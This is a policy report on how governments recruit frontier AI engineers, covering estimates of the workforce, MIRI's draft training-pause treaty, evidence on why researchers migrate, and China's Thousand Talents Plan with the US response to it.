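# State recruitment of frontier AI engineers, and what a training pause would do to it

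## Frontier AI engineers and what a training pause would stop

Several governments recruit abroad for the few people who know how to train the most capable AI models. China runs programmes to bring its emigrants home, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia hire through state-owned or state-funded companies and universities, and the UK, Canada and others offer easier visas or funded posts. Some AI researchers want governments to be able to slow or stop the training of more capable models by international agreement. No such agreement is in force, but one would take many of these specialists away from their usual work, and other governments might then make them offers.

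### What the engineers do

A frontier AI engineer is a researcher or engineer with hands-on experience of training the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Engineers first gather text, code and images, filter out junk and duplicates, and decide how much of each kind of data to use. In pre-training, they use thousands of specialised chips to adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts the data well. In post-training, they adjust the model further, partly with worked examples and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. The chips and the data centres that house them are called compute.

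Much of the work is debugging. Chips fail mid-run, the error rate jumps for no obvious reason, or a method that worked on a small model does not work on a large one. Engineers have to decide whether to carry on, return to an earlier saved copy or change the settings, while an expensive data centre sits idle.

In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, an August 2025 interview, Alex Heath asked David Luan why so few people can do frontier AI engineering well. Luan then headed Amazon's AGI (artificial general intelligence) research lab and had previously led research and engineering at OpenAI. He said that in ordinary software, one person can build the save button and another the cloud storage without interfering with each other's work. But a model is a single product, so a choice in pre-training can disrupt the work of the post-training team or of the people who make the model run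 fast, often unpredictably. Luan would therefore rather have ten of the best people than a hundred middling ones.

Some of what those ten people know is tacit, meaning that they learned it through practice and that papers and code do not fully record it. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell". *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on knowledge sharing in organisations, gives as examples the reasons behind old design decisions, the memory of past failures and unwritten rules of thumb. According to *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), Ford lost critical knowledge when it tried to replace people with AI, and is now trying to hire senior engineers back.

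The evidence on frontier training is mostly testimony from practitioners, and neither paper deals with it. Luan told Heath that newcomers from physics or quantitative finance become useful very fast, and that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. But he would want to surround newcomers with a few colleagues who had "already learned all the lessons from previous training attempts". If he is right, a state that recruits a small experienced core could train many of the other engineers itself, provided it has the compute for them to practise on. Luan hires such people, so he has some interest in describing them as scarce. He also said that each change in training methods lets outsiders catch up, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with reasoning models, which is a reason to doubt that experience is decisive.

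Automation makes the value of this experience harder to judge. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic argued in research published in June that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code merged into its codebase. Models that can write the code may soon do much of the debugging too. That could make experienced engineers less necessary, or let a few of them do work that once took hundreds.

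### How many there are

Estimates of the number of frontier AI engineers range from under 150 to tens of thousands. Luan gave the lowest, for the people he would trust with "a giant dollar amount of compute" to train a frontier model. He added about 500 more who would be extremely valuable alongside them, and thought the total was probably below 1,000.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that regards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for MIRI and estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research it would restrict. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the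 blogger thezvi, gives a sense of the companies' size by reproducing LinkedIn totals from July 2026 for all staff at three of them.

| Group | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People fit to direct a very large training budget | under 150 | Luan, in Heath |
| The same people plus other highly valuable contributors | probably under 1,000 | Luan, in Heath |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | about 5,000 | Scher and colleagues |
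| People able to contribute to restricted research | thousands or tens of thousands | Scher and colleagues |
| All staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 26,259 | thezvi |
| People who attend top AI conferences | about 70,000 | Scher and colleagues |

Estimates of the number of frontier AI engineers vary mostly because of differences in who is counted. Far fewer people can direct a training run than can contribute to one, and many people who have done neither could learn.

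The figures are also uncertain. Scher and colleagues reached 5,000 by adding up the contributor lists for six models: 470 names for GPT-5, 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. They then nearly doubled the total of 2,708 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish enough detail. A contributor list can include people who never worked on a training run, and the companies have probably grown since. The same passage puts the number of people critical to frontier development in the hundreds, but the evidence it cites is Luan's interview, so the low estimates rest largely on one well-placed person's guess.

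A reasonable estimate is that people with real experience of frontier training number in the low thousands, and those who could lead an effort in the hundreds at most. A state that wants to build a frontier model needs some of these potential leaders, but a treaty body that wants to prevent secret research has to consider a larger group, numbering in the tens of thousands.

### How states recruit

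In a state talent-recruitment programme, a government uses money, jobs or legal privileges to attract chosen specialists from abroad. One form is the return programme, which aims mainly at a country's own emigrants and foreign-trained nationals. China's Thousand Talents Plan is the best-known example. Another is the state employer, a company, university or institute that the government owns or mainly funds and that hires specialists itself, such as the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The lightest form is the admission scheme, a visa or residence route, such as the UK's Global Talent visa, that makes it easier for specialists to enter and stay but does not give them a job. Governments often combine these forms, for instance by attaching a fast visa to a funded university post.

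Meta hiring a researcher away from Google DeepMind in London is ordinary company hiring, even if the researcher moves overseas, because Meta chooses the person and pays for its own commercial reasons. The distinction between company hiring and state recruitment is less clear when the government owns the company. General skilled migration also differs from state recruitment because it admits anyone who meets a published standard, including nurses and welders, and the government isn't seeking a particular person or narrow specialism.

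Comparing state recruitment to espionage causes the most confusion. A spy takes secrets without the owner's consent, often while staying in the job, whereas an engineer who accepts a foreign post usually does so openly and lawfully, and brings skill that no employer owns. Some recruits may also copy files or hide a second contract, but a recruitment programme can succeed without either.

A recruitment programme's success depends on how many additional recruits it brings in, meaning people who would not have moved without it. Measuring this is harder than counting arrivals, because some arrivals would have come anyway.

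### What a pause would forbid

A training pause is an international agreement that stops or caps the training of more capable AI models for a period. MIRI's November 2025 draft is a detailed example. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first two members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. Other states could join as parties, and non-parties would lose access to AI chips from the coalition.

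The central rule is a cap on computation. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP in a training run gives a rough idea of how capable the model will be. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They propose these limits:

- Any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
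- For models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10²³ FLOP would be illegal.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance disclosure of code and data, and approval from both US and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach the lowest threshold and two years to reach the highest. The cap is well below the compute used to train frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times the permitted maximum, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 as of 2025. The draft would therefore freeze progress and also stop companies from repeating training runs they have already completed, though they could keep using the resulting models.

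A cap alone would weaken with time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a run at the legal limit three years into a pause would match one that used 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, which is 27 times the limit. The draft therefore also covers restricted research, which the agreement forbids or places under supervision, and includes measures to monitor chips and the employment of researchers. The restrictions cover better general training methods and more efficient AI chips.

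Much AI work would stay lawful under a pause. Companies could keep selling access to existing models. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling or task-specific robots could continue as long as it did not advance general capabilities. The technical body could also authorise larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles or safety evaluations.

A pause would affect engineers unevenly. Those who keep an existing chatbot running for customers or build models to read X-rays would still have jobs. Pre-training teams would have no legal work at their usual scale, and much of post-training would stop too. An idled engineer is a frontier AI engineer whose usual work a pause has forbidden or made pointless. For example, a data specialist's work might still be legal but pointless because there is no longer a training run to use the data. Scher and colleagues accept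 that technical experts "may find themselves unemployed as a result of this agreement". Employers would presumably move some affected engineers to permitted work, so fewer would be idled than affected.

The effect also depends on how long a pause lasts. An engineer might sit out six months on full pay. But Scher and colleagues envision a pause lasting decades, with restrictions lifted only after safety research has built a record of success over years. Few people would wait that long to resume a career.

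### The idea in 2026

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but interest in something milder has grown quickly. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" AI development once AI systems do much of the research (full text reprinted by thezvi). The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By September there were more than 1,300, according to Clarke (2026) in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

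The signatories are among the people whom a pause would idle. They are requesting the means to slow down later, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". In the count that thezvi reproduced, signatories made up about 10 per cent of all staff at Anthropic, 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose team includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* at the plan, companies in several countries would keep scaling up their models, slowly and under verification. That would leave many more engineers at work than MIRI's cap would. The group's separate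 proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, begins with a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government might enforce by making companies use all their compute to run models instead of training them. The number of engineers idled therefore depends heavily on the kind of pause governments choose.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. *Reason* magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. A national ban like this would leave engineers in the United States idle but would not bind other governments, so foreign recruiters would be freer than under a treaty.

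If an international pause took effect, which states would try to recruit the engineers it idled, and could the agreement discourage that recruitment? It might do so through counter-offers, in which the home state or its partners offer specialists pay or work so that they turn down foreign posts, or through non-recruitment commitments, in which states promise not to recruit a defined group of specialists from abroad. Today's programmes can show how well governments recruit while frontier training is legal and well paid. How well they would recruit during a pause has to be inferred, starting from what makes AI researchers move.

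## What makes an AI researcher change country

An engineer choosing between a job in San Francisco and one in Beijing or Abu Dhabi compares salary, taxes, access to compute, colleagues and freedom to publish. They also need the right to live in the country, a place their family will accept, and some confidence that neither government will act against them. Nobody appears to have asked frontier AI engineers how much each of these factors matters to them. The closest evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers, records of where conference authors work, and economists' studies of how people respond to taxes.

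### What researchers say

The most relevant survey is now old. Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021), in *Skilled and Mobile*, questioned people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two prestigious AI conferences. They contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and 524 (17 per cent) completed the survey. Of these, 209 lived in the United States and only 21 in China. Respondents ticked every factor that would matter to them in deciding whether to move to another country:

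| Factor | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate | 66% |
| Personal relations | 60% |
| Ease of immigration, or incentives to immigrate | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties where they live now | 24% |

These percentages show how many people care about a factor, not how much they care. The top category, "professional opportunities", is also very broad. It could include pay, compute, colleagues and freedom to publish, so a government can't tell from the 91 per cent which of them to spend money on.

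The survey also asked respondents which countries they had more than a 25 per cent chance of moving to within three years. Of those living outside the United States, 58 per cent named it, followed by the UK (35 per cent), Canada (28 per cent), Switzerland (25 per cent) and France (16 per cent). China appealed mainly to people who had studied there; 53 per cent of respondents with a Chinese first degree named it. Only 37 per cent of US residents said they did not intend to move anywhere, so judging by their answers, most were open to leaving.

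### Where they went

Far fewer have left. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up a random sample of NeurIPS 2019 papers. Of the 675 authors, 100 had a first degree from China and were studying or working at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 per cent. The study also classified institutions by headquarters location, so someone in an American company's Beijing office could count as having stayed.

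Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took leadership roles at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. If David Luan is right that a small experienced core can train everyone else, a government might care more about recruiting one such person than about how many researchers arrive in total.

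The largest recent count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of its Carnegie China centre published in September 2026. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of those authors (10,280, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix) in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作*, 2026). They took career histories from OpenReview, the conference's submission site, where researchers enter their own details. They processed the histories with AI coding tools and human checks, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). They treat the country of a person's first degree as the country of origin.

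| Measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all researchers who work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share of all researchers who work in the US | 46% | 34% |
| Share of all researchers who are of Chinese origin | 46% | 57% |
| Share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |

The last row is China's retention rate. Retention rates elsewhere in 2025 were 89 per cent for the United States, 77 per cent for South Korea and 60 per cent for Europe.

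China's share grew because it produced more of the world's AI researchers and because a larger share of them work at home, and the two changes contributed about equally. Multiplying the last two rows for 2025 (69 per cent of 57 per cent) gives about 39 per cent, so researchers of Chinese origin account for nearly all of the 41 per cent of AI researchers who worked in China. People from all other countries make up less than two percentage points. The retention rate doesn't separate people who never left from people who went abroad and came back, so it can't be used to judge how well return programmes work. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford, which found that China now produces frontier-model researchers who never trained, worked or published abroad.

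Ma and Yang also report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures seem to compare where researchers work with where they took their first degree, so they would include moves made before 2025. About 34 per cent of the 10,280 researchers, or 3,500 people, worked in the United States, and about 13 per cent, or 1,340, took their first degree there. The difference is close to 2,145, and the same calculation for China gives a figure close to −1,729.

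Press reports have misread another of the study's numbers, a 30:1 "balance of talent flows" between the two countries. The Carnegie Endowment study gives the equivalent ratio for 2022 as 46 people of Chinese origin in the United States for every one of US origin in China, so the ratio doesn't count Chinese researchers who return home, such as a Tsinghua graduate who earns a doctorate at Stanford and then takes a job in Shanghai. But IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) said that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, only one "made the reverse move", and the Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) described the one as making "the opposite journey". These descriptions could easily lead readers to conclude that hardly any Chinese researchers go home.

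The ratio also reflects the sizes of the two groups, since the sample has more than four times as many Chinese-origin researchers as US-origin ones. Adjusting for that, a Chinese-origin researcher was about seven times as likely to work in the United States as a US-origin researcher was to work in China. That gap is still large, but it measures how little China attracts Americans, who are not the main target of return programmes.

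Comparisons between the two years need caution because the 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample, while the 2025 edition covers the 40 per cent of authors whose careers Ma and Yang could trace. If researchers in one country keep fuller profiles, that country will be overrepresented. *The Economist* separately found that 51 per cent of NeurIPS 2025 authors had started out in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019, 凤凰网 reported. This supports the trend, though 51 per cent is somewhat lower than Carnegie's 57 per cent. Recent US visa restrictions and research funding cuts may not have affected these figures yet, because many of these authors chose where to study or work years ago.

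A country's share of conference authors is also a poor guide to how many frontier AI engineers it has, or could persuade to return. NeurIPS covers a wide range of technical AI research, and an author may be a doctoral student who has never worked on a large training run. The companies that do such runs keep much of their work secret, so some of their best engineers may publish nothing. Conference authors and frontier engineers can be quite different groups. *The Economist* found that 15 per cent of the contributors to GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree, while a leaked list suggested that half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence lab came from China.

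### Pay and tax

Frontier companies pay so much that most governments would struggle to compete on money alone. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures in Fortune (2026). Employees receive salaries and bonuses on top of that, and some researchers and engineers received one-time bonuses of several million dollars, according to CTech, an Israeli technology news site. Anthropic's employee bill reached $1.7 billion in a single quarter of 2026, or $107,000 per worker each month (about $1.3 million a year), according to Kabir (2026) in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. Rival companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and occasionally more than a billion, for the most sought-after experts in 2025, according to Wilkins in *Well Stocked*.

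Reuters reported in 2023 that Qiming, one of China's recruitment programmes, typically offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, or about $420,000 to $700,000. Even the top of that range is less than half of one year's average stock award at OpenAI, and a signing bonus is paid only once. China also offers foreign scientists research grants, but these mostly fund the research and add little to the researcher's personal income.

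The company averages include staff who don't train models, and a few very large awards can pull an average well above typical pay. Much of the pay is in shares, and a pause could reduce their value. An engineer who would owe half of a $1.5 million income in tax at home could keep the same amount from a tax-free post that paid $750,000.

Economists have measured how much tax differences affect which country highly skilled people live in. They express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of these people in a country divided by the percentage change in the share of income they keep after tax. If the tax rate falls from 50 to 45 per cent, people keep 55 cents of each dollar instead of 50, an increase of 10 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, the number of these people in the country would also rise by 10 per cent.

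In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (2015), Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva used patent records from 1977 to 2000 to follow inventors in eight rich countries. They focused on "superstars", the top 1 per cent by number of patents and how often later patents cited them. To separate the effect of tax from other changes in a country, they compared them with slightly less successful inventors in the same country and year, who were less likely to earn enough to pay the top tax rate.

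The elasticity was between 0.63 and 1 for foreign superstars, depending on the comparison group, but only 0.02 to 0.03 for those living in their home country. A 10 per cent rise in the share of income kept would therefore increase the number of foreign superstars by about 6 to 10 per cent and hardly change the number of domestic ones. A government using money to recruit would do better with people who already live outside their own country, as many frontier AI engineers do.

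Denmark's tax break for highly paid foreigners produced a bigger response. Since 1991, new arrivals on high salaries have been able to pay a flat tax of about 30 per cent for up to three years, instead of an average of about 55 per cent. To qualify, they must earn roughly as much as the top 1 per cent of Danish earners, about €103,000 in 2009. *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2013) compared foreigners above this threshold with those just below it. The number above the threshold doubled relative to the slightly lower-paid group, which implies an elasticity of 1.5 to 2.

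Employers kept part of the three-year tax cut by paying foreign recruits less. Pre-tax pay fell by 5 to 10 per cent for foreigners who qualified, relative to those who did not, and rose sharply for those who stayed after the three years ended. A state employer that advertises tax-free income could likewise offer a lower salary, so take-home pay is a better basis for comparing offers.

These estimates suggest that higher take-home pay attracts foreign specialists, but a country that has few of them won't gain many this way. Suppose 20 foreign engineers would work in a small country anyway, and its government raises their take-home pay by half. An elasticity of 1 would mean 10 more engineers, and an elasticity of 2 would mean 20 more, which might be enough for a core team but hardly for a whole industry.

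These numbers are weak evidence about frontier AI engineers. The inventor data end in 2000, and the Danish study left out researchers, who qualify for the scheme under separate rules. Kleven and colleagues also expect the response to be larger in a small country that starts with few highly paid foreigners. Someone who already earns over $1 million a year may care more about the work than about another 10 per cent.

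### The work itself

The survey evidence on colleagues comes from people at the start of their careers. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, asked AI doctoral students at leading US universities what made a job attractive. According to Zwetsloot et al., the factors that students most often rated extremely important included colleagues, opportunities for growth, research interests, technical challenges and location. Good colleagues are harder for a recruiter to secure with money than a good laboratory, because each of them wants to know who else is coming.

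These surveys give no separate figure for compute, although it may be the most important part of an offer to a frontier AI engineer, who can't do the job without enough chips. The clearest sign of its importance is that returning to China became more attractive once companies there were training competitive models. Matt Sheehan told KrASIA, an Asian technology news site, that five or ten years earlier "there were very few opportunities to work at the forefront of AI in China", and that by 2025 there were many. Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, then moved to the Chinese technology company Tencent. Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou all had booths at NeurIPS to recruit returnees. These offers came from private companies, and a government might take credit for returns that the companies' jobs caused.

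The inventor study gives some indirect evidence that good work attracts researchers. Akcigit and colleagues found that inventors were less sensitive to a country's tax rate if their employer did a large share of its research there. Perhaps they valued being close to the main laboratory, though their employers may have influenced where they lived. Either explanation would make it hard to use a tax break to lure one engineer away from a large team.

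A country's reputation for excellent science isn't enough on its own to attract researchers. In a 2012 survey of 2,314 readers of *Nature*, more than 60 per cent expected the best biological and physical science to be happening in China by 2020, but only 8 per cent said they would move there.

There is even less evidence on freedom to publish. Sheehan and Zhuang found that many of the 87 researchers who stayed at US institutions had moved from universities to companies by 2025. Companies generally allow less publication than universities, so many researchers seem willing to give up some freedom to publish for better pay, more compute or more interesting problems. They might still refuse a post where they could publish nothing or where a government controlled their contacts abroad. Someone who expects to return to an open research career has more to lose from secrecy than someone who plans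 to stay in the post.

### Visas, family and political risk

Visas affect whether researchers can move more than whether they want to. In the 2019 survey, 69 per cent of respondents in the United States called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good AI research there, compared with 44 per cent in the UK and 29 per cent in Canada. These were the three most popular destinations. In Switzerland, China, Germany and France, only 10 to 18 per cent said the same. Popular countries may attract more complaints because more foreigners are trying to get in, but easy entry had not made the other four countries more popular.

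Visa trouble can still lead people to leave. In a CSET survey of AI doctoral graduates who had left the United States, a third called the US immigration system highly relevant to their decision, although more cited job opportunities (58 per cent) or family and friends (57 per cent) abroad. The Trump administration has since proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, a common route for skilled workers. The proposal gives other governments a chance to recruit these workers, though the fee would probably deter people who haven't yet arrived more than it would drive out permanent residents.

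The figures on family help explain why return programmes aim at emigrants. A Chinese-born engineer may have ageing parents in Shanghai and no language barrier there. An American or Indian engineer would give up more by moving there, and a government can do little about that except help with schools, housing and a partner's job.

Political risk affects researchers differently depending on their nationality. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays to visa renewals for Chinese researchers in the United States after 2018, searches of phones and laptops by customs officials, and a series of prosecutions, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Even so, 87 of the 100 researchers in the follow-up stayed in the United States. The pressure may have had more effect on researchers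 who hadn't yet left China, since Ma and Yang name tighter US visa rules as one likely reason more Chinese researchers now stay at home.

### Counting additional recruits

People move for many reasons, so a programme's list of arrivals is weak evidence of how many of them would not have moved without it.

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers abroad, and 100 of them would come home over the next six years without any programme. The government offers $500,000 to everyone who returns, and 130 do. It can announce 130 recruits at $500,000 each, but only 30 of them came because of the offer. The government paid all 130, a total of $65 million, so each additional recruit cost about $2.2 million.

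Nobody can observe how many recruits would have come without the offer. The 10 per cent return rate in the example matches what Sheehan and Zhuang found, but some of their ten returnees may have had government money. An evaluator needs a comparison group of similar researchers who didn't get the offer.

Kleven and colleagues used foreigners who earned slightly too little to qualify for the Danish tax cut as a comparison group. Foreigners made up 7.5 per cent of the top 0.5 per cent of earners in Denmark, and without the scheme the share would have been about 4 per cent. So only a little under half of the highly paid foreigners were there because of the scheme, even though the response was very large by the standards of this research. A programme that chooses its recruits individually has no earnings threshold, but an evaluator can compare applicants who narrowly won an award with those who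 narrowly missed one, and check how many of the unsuccessful applicants moved anyway.

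## China's Thousand Talents Plan, 2008 to 2018

China was trying to bring its scientists home long before anyone recruited them for AI. In 1950 an association of scientific workers in China wrote to a group of Chinese scientists in the United States asking them to return, according to *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. From 1994 to 2004 the Hundred People Plan supported 1,069 researchers, 702 of them from overseas, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Strategies for Nurturing and Supporting STI Talents in China* (2025).

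The Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, was much larger. *Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022) reports that it brought more than 7,600 scientists to China, most of them Chinese nationals. The plan covered all of natural science and engineering and ended before ChatGPT was released, so its record is evidence about return programmes in general, not about AI.

### Who ran it and who could join

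The Communist Party and the central government ran the plan together. *Detailed Rules for the “Thousand Talents Program” High-Level Foreign Expert Project* (2011), a Party notice translated by CSET, describes the division of work on the track for foreigners. A Party group on talent policy set the overall aims, a Special Projects Office reviewed the candidates, and a working group approved each recruit. The employer, usually a university or research institute, did the recruiting.

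The plan's four original tracks each aimed to recruit about 500 people over five to ten years, or about 2,000 in total, though the name suggests a target of 1,000 and the Japan Science and Technology Agency gives that figure. One track was for key industries, one for universities and laboratories, one for state-owned companies and banks, and one for entrepreneurs. The plan had recruited more than 1,500 people by 2012.

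Applicants to the main tracks could have any nationality, but they normally had to be 55 or younger and hold a doctorate from outside China. They also needed a qualification such as a professorship at a prominent foreign university, a senior job at a well-known company or ownership of a valuable technology. The government later added a youth track, usually called Young Thousand Talents, and a track for experts without Chinese ancestry.

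| Track | Usual age limit | Time in China |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 55 | Full-time post for at least three years |
| Short-term | 55 | At least two months a year |
| Youth | under 40 | Full-time |
| Foreign experts | 65 | At least nine months a year for three years |

Selectors seem to have applied some of these criteria loosely. Youth-track recruits were supposed to have a doctorate from a leading foreign university, but Ash and colleagues found that 39 per cent had earned theirs in China. Nearly all had done research in a developed country, though, and 60 per cent had been postdoctoral researchers in the United States.

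The short-term track let a professor keep a job in Michigan and spend the summer in Wuhan. Ash and colleagues report that senior recruits usually held part-time posts in China, while almost everyone on the youth track moved there.

### From first contact to contract

Scientists needed a Chinese employer before the state would consider them for an award. On the youth track, employers such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences had to find candidates and apply on their behalf, according to CSET.

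The foreign-expert track had more stages. After an employer and a scientist reached a preliminary understanding, the employer sent a report to its provincial government or ministry. The State Administration of Foreign Experts Affairs then organised an expert evaluation, and the Special Projects Office convened a second panel before the working group decided. The employer signed a contract only after that decision.

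Ash and colleagues collected figures for the youth track from 2011 to 2017. Employers put forward 16,190 applicants, and the government selected 3,589 of them (22 per cent). The annual intake rose from 152 to 1,228. Of those selected, 3,083 took up their posts and 506 did not, although some of the 506 may have gone to a different Chinese institution.

Employers also had help from recruitment stations overseas. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, identified at least 600 of them, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. Alumni associations, business groups and professional societies ran the stations under contract to Chinese governments. A station could receive up to $20,000 a year for running costs, plus a bonus for recruiting scientists.

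### The money

Youth-track recruits received a one-off, tax-free payment of 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) and could apply for another 1 to 3 million yuan for research. Foreign experts on long contracts received 1 million yuan from the central government, and their employers were to provide 3 to 5 million yuan in research funds. The package for foreign experts also covered housing, medical care, tax and residence, and came with the title "National Specially Enlisted Expert". Anyone who broke the contract might have to repay part of the money.

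Ash and colleagues put total spending on the plan at $750 million, or about $99,000 per recruit. They also cite an estimate of $550 million to $1.1 billion for signing bonuses alone, so the total is uncertain. Even at the top of that range, the average bonus would be about $145,000, a tenth of OpenAI's average stock award for one year.

The national figures leave out a lot of local money. Guangdong, Shanghai and Tianjin set up their own versions of the plan. The city of Beijing created one scheme in 2008 for leading specialists in its Zhongguancun technology district and another in 2009 for overseas talent, according to *The Evolution of China's Foreign Talent Policy*. The Japan Science and Technology Agency judges that local governments' support for scientists is as substantial as the central government's.

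Some of this money was probably spent on moving researchers within China. Universities competed for researchers with national titles because the titles brought the universities funding and prestige, and some researchers moved from one institution to the next for higher pay. In 2020 the Ministry of Education told universities to stop using titles as a condition of employment and stop outbidding each other on salary.

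### The contracts that caused alarm

In November 2019 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise*, a staff report with several talent-programme contracts attached. Some contracts forbade recruits to disclose the arrangement, which gave them a reason to hide a second post from their US employer and the agencies funding their research. Other terms gave the Chinese institution ownership of the results or obliged recruits to bring in other researchers. Some recruits needed permission from the Chinese side to leave.

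The subcommittee also described "shadow labs" in China, where recruits duplicated their US research. In one case, a postdoctoral researcher took more than 30,000 files from a US national laboratory before leaving for China.

Recruits on the senior tracks typically held a second post. The plan "often allowed or even encouraged" recruits to keep their US jobs, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). The evidence for secrecy clauses and duties to recruit others comes from a small number of contracts, and investigators tend to obtain contracts from people they already suspect. The published rules for foreign experts contain neither requirement. Nobody has examined a representative sample of contracts, so it is unknown how common these requirements were.

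Ownership of results is harder to judge. Universities and companies everywhere claim rights to what their full-time staff invent, so it would not be unusual for a Chinese university to do the same. Problems arise when one person has two employers, or when a US agency has paid for the same research. The Japan Science and Technology Agency describes a similar problem with joint laboratories that recruits set up between their Chinese and foreign universities, where it was often unclear who owned the results.

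The Australian researchers concluded from one contract they obtained, involving a district government in Chengdu, that recruitment stations had quotas for technical information as well as for people. If such quotas were widespread, the stations were partly collecting intelligence, but this claim too rests on very few documents.

### The US response

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began asking universities about grant holders who might have undisclosed foreign posts. That November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage in which it also prosecuted academics for hiding links with China. By then the Chinese government had begun removing information about the Thousand Talents Plan from the internet, and programmes with other names later replaced it.

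Some of the prosecutions succeeded. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, had concealed his place in the plan while receiving $4.1 million in NIH grants, and a court sentenced him to 37 months in prison in 2021. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his membership and of tax offences, but he was not charged with espionage. According to the Justice Department, his contract with Wuhan University of Technology offered up to $50,000 a month, 1 million yuan for living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. It required at least nine months' work a year, though he was also running a laboratory at Harvard.

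Other cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. The Justice Department closed the China Initiative the next month, after critics had accused it of racial profiling.

Congress defined a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The US government already had a broad definition of an ordinary foreign talent recruitment programme. That definition, reproduced in University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs*, covers almost anything of value that a foreign state or an organisation linked to it gives an individual, including research funding, free travel and honorific titles.

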